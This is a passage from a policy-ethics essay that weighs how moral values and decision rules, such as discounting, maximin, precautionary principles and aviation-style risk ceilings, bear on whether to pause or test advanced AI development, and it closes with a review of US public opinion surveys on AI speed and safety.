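This factual disagreement can affect the choice of policy more than the moral disagreement between the doctor and the philosopher. If full speed carried the sceptics' 0.12% risk, the doctor would choose full speed and the philosopher would choose testing. At the concerned group's 20%, both would choose the pause. One sceptic thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response. The philosopher would choose the pause in both cases, but the doctor would choose testing at 1%.

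### People who may never be born

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) gives the best-known argument that future people should dominate the choice. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10^13 possible lives.

Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By this reasoning, the ten-point cut from the invented pause would justify a delay of 100 million years.

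On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people. Somebody who is never conceived misses nothing, so extinction is bad because of what it does to those who die. Bostrom accepts that someone with this view may care about speed as well as safety, since people alive now must survive long enough to enjoy the benefits.

Much of the appeal of the person-affecting view comes from the implications of rejecting it. If 10^23 possible people each count as much as a living person, the 8.2 billion people alive today barely affect the total. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that some estimates of the future population are so large that even a 10^−30 chance of catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths. He thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global disaster, so the argument, taken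 literally, would make it wrong to cross the street.

But a strict person-affecting view has an implication at least as hard to accept. On that view, choosing a policy that makes life in 2200 far worse than it could have been, though still worth living, wrongs no one alive then. Any big policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. The people alive in 2200 would not have been better off under another policy, because they would never have existed.

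Someone could reasonably reject both extremes and let future people count for something without outweighing everyone alive. How much they count makes no difference for most of the policies in the invented table, because the pause comes out best for the doctor even if future generations are given no weight. Häggström considers the argument about distant generations an impractical detour when AI might kill everybody by 2030. That seems right for a one-year pause, but it isn't right for a pause of several decades.

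### Does later welfare count for less?

There are good factual reasons to discount the future. Later generations may be richer, so an extra dollar would help them less, and they may not exist at all. The moral dispute is about "pure time preference", which means caring less about someone's welfare only because it comes later.

At a discount rate of 3%, one death today counts as worse than 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. It's hard to see why being born later should make a person's death matter so much less. But people do care more about the near future, and a government that gave equal weight to every later century could demand almost any sacrifice from its present citizens.

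Discounting could change the philosopher's mind about the ten-year pause. Suppose the population stays constant and life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. With no discounting, the philosopher prefers the ten-year pause. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the ten-year and one-year pauses are about equally good, and at 3% the philosopher prefers one year, as the doctor does. Bostrom says his argument still holds with some discounting, but the figure of 10 million years would not hold at a steady 3%.

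### Extinction and the worst case

Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of extinction, and another a 12% chance of a disaster that kills 90% of people and leaves 820 million survivors who can rebuild. Expected deaths are 820 million under the first policy and about 886 million under the second.

The doctor prefers the 10% chance of extinction. Many people would prefer the other policy, even if they give no weight to the number of possible future lives, because they want their culture, their families and the work of earlier generations to continue. Each victim does lose just as much either way, and a defender of the doctor could add that survivors of the smaller disaster would have to live with grief and hunger. But that leaves out what the victims themselves may want to outlive them. If the doctor counted the end of humanity as an additional loss, as bad as all the deaths it involves,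 he or she would rate the one-year and ten-year pauses about equally.

People also disagree about how to act when nobody knows the probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates the problem with a six-sided die that has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and arithmetic can't narrow that range. In CSET's view, most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind.

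Suppose the risk at full speed is somewhere between 2% and 10%. The finance minister would choose full speed if she planned for the midpoint of 6%, but testing if she planned for 10%. Planning for the worst makes sense when a mistake would be permanent. But people can imagine a terrible worst case for nearly every policy. A pause could end in a war that advanced AI might have prevented, so planning for the worst doesn't automatically favour delay.

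### Should the ill and the poor come first?

A person with months to live can't wait for a safer launch of superintelligence. Bostrom argues in his work on its timing that if worse-off people have a stronger moral claim, their interest in speed should count for more.

People can also disagree about who counts as worse off. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, who will both die at 30 without treatment. A single dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. Someone who thinks years already lived make a person better off would give it to the child. Bostrom thinks their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's may be stronger because he will die sooner. The answer affects how much weight old people should get in decisions about AI, since they have had more years but have fewer left.

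The doctor would choose testing over the pause only if each death during the delay counted about ten times as much as a death in the catastrophe. But if full speed carries only a 2% risk, the doctor chooses testing even without giving deaths during the delay extra weight.

The argument also depends on whether AI would help the poor. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a Forecasting Research Institute panel survey from June and July 2026, the median expert predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. That difference would be a large benefit to some of the world's poorest people. But many forecasters doubted that new treatments would reduce these deaths much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep them high. Someone who puts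 the poor first could therefore support a pause together with more spending on clinics.

### Consent

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people they may be putting in danger.

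Häggström accepts that giving everybody a veto would prevent almost any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Children and future generations still couldn't vote, and a majority could impose the danger on a minority that objected.

An opponent of a pause could say that people with cancer haven't consented to it either. The usual reply is that endangering someone is worse than failing to help them. That reply works well against a company that claims a duty to hurry, but less well in defense of a government that legally stops others from developing a cure, which is closer to preventing a rescue than to not attempting one. Still, a patient's claim to be rescued doesn't obviously include a right to risk everyone else's life.

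Consent and a limit on risk are separate values. If voters knowingly chose testing, with its 15% risk, someone who cares about consent could accept the result, but the lawyer with the 2% limit could not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction for continued AI development, and he calls the risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying this limit to each new model separately. With a 2% risk per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

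### Liberty, power and national advantage

People who value liberty may support or oppose a pause in AI development. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could also move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater danger of a coup. But fast progress also threatens liberty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would be followed by two of today's eight largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040.

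People who agree on how likely each danger is can still disagree morally about how bad a lasting dictatorship would be compared with extinction. If the doctor considered dictatorship half as bad as extinction, testing would be the better choice only if dictatorship were more than about nine percentage points likelier under the pause than under testing. A smaller difference would be enough for someone who thinks life without freedom is barely worth living.

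Disagreements about national advantage also involve both facts and values. In the earlier example, a slowdown cuts a 20% risk of catastrophe to 12% if the country keeps its lead but raises it to 30% if it loses the lead. If the chance of losing the lead is 30%, the slowdown lowers the overall risk to 17.4%, so someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should support it.

Suppose a citizen considers losing the lead a fifth as bad as extinction, even if no catastrophe follows. That raises the slowdown's total by about four points, to 21.6, and makes full speed look better. The citizen may have good reasons, for instance if the rival is a dictatorship that would use AI to dominate other countries. But a citizen of the rival country could make the same argument, and the two countries can't both be ahead. Someone who would give up the lead if the rival were equally free and peaceful cares about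 freedom and peace rather than the lead itself, and should count those directly.

### Deaths, years or dollars

An analyst makes some of these moral choices just by picking a unit. Malaria kills mostly young children, so counting years of life instead of deaths raises its importance relative to heart disease. Counting dollars gives more weight to richer people. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey estimated that American chatbot users would require an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month, but noted that a minority of heavy users accounts for much of this average. A delay could therefore look very expensive even if most users would hardly miss the better model.

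The same panel's forecasts can make rapid progress look wonderful or pointless.

| Measure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Global life satisfaction in 2040, from 0 to 10 | About 5.5 | About 5.5 |
| Chance that AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

People who judge by life expectancy have to weigh ten extra years against the added danger, while those who judge by life satisfaction see almost no gain. Forecasters expect people to report about the same satisfaction however fast AI improves.

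Counting deaths doesn't give a clear answer either. If a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of today's population, eight more percentage points of risk mean at least 66 million expected deaths by 2100. If the gap in deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria lasted from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would prevent about 57 million deaths. Both totals are incomplete, because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity and AI could also cure other diseases.

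The finance minister's choice of testing over the pause also depends on her measuring outcomes only in income. This treats a person's death as no worse than the loss of what that person would have earned. Jones values a year of life at about six years of consumption. If the minister did the same, she would accept at most 0.11 points of extinction risk for a month of faster growth, instead of 0.67, and she would choose the pause.

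## How can a government choose when values stay disputed?

The doctor, the philosopher, the finance minister and the lawyer may never agree about what matters most, but a government that represents all four still has to pick a policy. It could start by choosing a rule for deciding. The table applies five common rules to the six invented policies.

| Rule | Choice among the six policies | When it works best | How it can go wrong |
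|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost-benefit analysis | Testing or the pause, depending on the exchange rate | People accept the same probabilities and values | A tiny chance of vast harm can outweigh everything else |
| Maximin (least bad worst case) | Depends on what counts as the worst case | Avoiding the worst case means giving up little | Society may lose huge benefits to avoid an unlikely harm |
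| Strong precautionary principle | None, since all six are dangerous | Only one option carries a serious risk | Every option may break the rule |
| Weak precautionary principle | No particular policy | Officials use uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing | Nobody can tell from it how much caution is enough |
| Ceiling on risk | The fastest policy under the ceiling | People agree on a limit that some policy can meet | The limit may be impossible to meet, or too loose |

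### Tiny chances of vast harm

In expected cost-benefit analysis, an analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each policy, and recommends the policy with the highest total. The minister can then see where she and the doctor disagree. But the method can't resolve their dispute, because they would assign different values to the same outcomes.

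The economist James Broughel, who wrote *Rules for Robots* for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns against Pascal's mugging, the argument that any cost is justified if it reduces even the most remote chance of human extinction. If a law lowered that chance by one in a billion, it would save 8.2 expected lives among the 8.2 billion people alive today, worth $82 million at $10 million each. Counting 10^23 possible future people would raise the figure to 100 trillion expected lives, which almost no cost could outweigh.

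Broughel proposes requiring evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He accepts strict rules when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, for example if some AI software would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

So the warning applies to arguments that need both a tiny probability and an enormous number of future lives. At a risk of 20%, or even 1%, the case for testing holds even if we count only people alive today, so the warning doesn't apply. At the 0.12% that sceptics gave in the 2023 experiment, the case does depend on counting future people, though a chance of about 1 in 800 is not tiny.

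Broughel also thinks governments should generally rely on markets and growing wealth to cope with AI's dangers instead of trying to prevent them. He lists eight scenarios and finds this approach better in four and prevention clearly better in none. But in two of those four, advanced AI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two, he assumes that policy can't achieve its goal. His count is therefore little help in deciding what to do when AI is dangerous and prevention could work.

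### Planning for the worst

Under maximin, a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls this generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but makes exceptions, including when nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. AI may be such a case. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

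He takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either earn you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice. Gardiner defends maximin when three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the extra gains, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

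The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He imagines a technology that might either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which seems absurd. A society that spent heavily to prevent every conceivable catastrophe might also have no money left to prevent very bad harms that have a 90% chance of happening.

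Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise. A permanent ban on advanced AI would clearly fail the condition about gains, but a one-year pause would come much closer to meeting it because most people would still get the benefits later.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome, can't settle the dispute about values because extinction is possible under all six invented policies, which makes their worst outcomes equally bad. A government could instead plan for the highest credible risk, but the doctor and the minister would still disagree if that risk were 20%.

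The strong precautionary principle requires regulation even when nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Broughel illustrates the danger of too much caution with golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years.

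The weak version of the precautionary principle holds only that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to past cases in which people ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. The weak version is enough to reject the view that governments should leave frontier AI alone until somebody proves it dangerous, but it doesn't help them choose between testing and a pause.

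### One in a billion

Sunstein also cites experiments in which people decided how to divide goods. Most wanted the highest average, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. A ceiling on risk is similar, because society gets the fastest progress it can without exceeding the ceiling.

Aviation has the best-known ceiling on risk. The US aviation regulator's *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024) advises that a failure that would kill two or more people should have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. This limit applies to each type of failure, so the limit for the whole plane is looser. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours and divides it among an assumed 100 types of fatal failure, which gives one in a billion for each.

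A passenger who spent a month (about 730 hours) in the air would therefore face roughly a 0.007% chance of a fatal failure. If three companies each operated at the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month, everyone on Earth would face a risk of about 3% a month. That is about 400 times the passenger's risk, and nobody could opt out of it.

If each of the three companies had to meet the hourly limit of one in a billion, the total risk over 30 months would be about 1 in 15,000, compared with 60% under the 1% cap. Even the safest rule in Gan's model left a 2% risk, so on those figures an aviation-style ceiling would amount to a ban.

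The two limits differ so much partly because they are based on different questions. Lifland and colleagues suggest setting the AI limit at whatever the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. Their 1% is a rough guess at what is feasible, and the lawyer could reasonably object that a feasible risk may still be unacceptable. Advanced AI could bring far greater benefits than a flight, which is a reason to tolerate more risk but doesn't show that 3% a month is tolerable.

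Another part of the aviation standard may be easier to copy than the number. The FAA requires designers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely, and to make sure the failure won't cause a catastrophe. It also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. An AI regulator could similarly require that no single broken monitor, stolen password or careless employee could let a dangerous system escape. Inspectors could check this even if they disagreed about the probability of catastrophe.

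The FAA also has looser limits for less serious failures, such as one in 10 million per hour for those that might kill a passenger but not destroy the plane. Lifland and colleagues would like AI to have several limits too, for outcomes ranging from catastrophe to extinction. A government could then be very strict about extinction without stopping every project that might cause a smaller disaster. It could also revise the limits as people learned more, as with an adaptive speed limit.

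### Agreeing on a direction

When no rule settles the argument, a government can look for changes that people with different values would all support. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call their version of this a "vector field" approach. Each point in the field is a set of values, and an arrow at that point shows how the prospect of superintelligence should change what people with those values want from policy.

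Suppose someone gives a goal, such as economic equality, an emphasis of X today. In special circumstances, they should give it an emphasis of f(X). A socialist and a libertarian start from very different values of X, but the circumstances may give both a reason to raise their emphasis, or both a reason to lower it. If every ideology needed its own answer, f would be just a "lookup table", and the approach would be useless.

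Fairness is one case where people with different values can favor the same direction of policy. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues argue that anyone who cares about fairness should therefore want her to share the benefits if things go well. People can agree on this while disagreeing about how much she should get.

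The approach is less helpful for trading progress against risk. Bostrom and colleagues want both faster progress and more work on safety, and they say the importance of getting the benefits soon depends on a person's values. But looking for a shared direction still works for the invented policies. All four people prefer testing to full speed at a 20% risk, so they can pass a testing law together and argue about the pause afterwards.

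But their agreement depends on the facts. If the risk at full speed were below about 7.5%, the minister would oppose testing, because the lost growth would lower expected income more than the added safety would raise it.

She might also oppose a first step because of what it could lead to. At a 10% risk, she prefers testing to full speed and full speed to the pause. If she thought a testing law had more than about a one in five chance of turning into a year's pause, she would vote against it. She might support the law if it had an expiry date.

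### Who may decide?

Amodei wants AI companies and governments to coordinate on the pace of development, with outside evaluators working inside each company. Karpf doubts that these evaluators would stay independent. He argues that they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what its employees do, and that if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires them and can impose huge fines.

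Karpf was responding to Amodei's September essay. The November essay answers part of his objection by calling for a law that would make evaluators compulsory. Having a public agency pay the evaluators, perhaps with a levy on the companies, would help further.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that decisions about pace should be made through democratic processes rather than by "any one lab, company, or special interest group". But under its proposal, developers would still decide whether to release their models. The government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could go ahead without penalty. Congress could still vote for a slower pace, but it would need to create other powers to enforce it.

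A sensible division of work would have experts estimate the delays and risks, and elected representatives choose the exchange rate or the ceiling. Knowing how to build AI doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. But this division requires companies to share what they know. Even a fair vote in Congress would also leave out most of the people at risk, who live in other countries.

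### What the public wants

Several surveys have asked Americans about the speed and safety of AI development. Vigers and Lall report a 2025 Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and Balara (2025) reports one by Fox News. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, offered voters a series of either-or choices in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is the most recent of the four.

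| Survey | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Nationally representative US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
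| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Same survey | Same sample | Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| Same survey | Same sample | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 64%, about 25% and 8% |

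These results justify moving toward more safety rules. Large majorities want more of them than they think they would get if AI developed at full speed, and this view crosses party lines. In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a Change Research survey of 1,741 registered voters, found that they still preferred regulation when America might lose its lead as a result. But most people don't want to stop AI altogether. Voters chose standards over a ban by three to one, and about half of adults consider promoting innovation highly important, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

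The wording makes the exact percentages hard to interpret. Gallup combined AI safety with data security, so the 80% could include someone who worried only about hackers reading their medical records. Fox News linked speed to competition with China, which left no natural answer for someone who wanted faster cures. AP-NORC asked about pace without mentioning that slowing down might have drawbacks.

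The surveys also can't show who should be in charge. Fox News found voters divided over who should regulate AI, and 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party could handle it well. A majority's worry also doesn't show that the risk is high, since most respondents have no special knowledge of it.

None of these questions gave the length of a delay or the size of the risk it would remove. Three months and ten years both count as "more slowly", so the answers can't settle whether to choose testing or a pause. A better survey would ask whether people would accept getting new cancer treatments three months later if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. By varying the delay and the cut in risk, researchers could estimate how long the public would wait for a given gain in safety.
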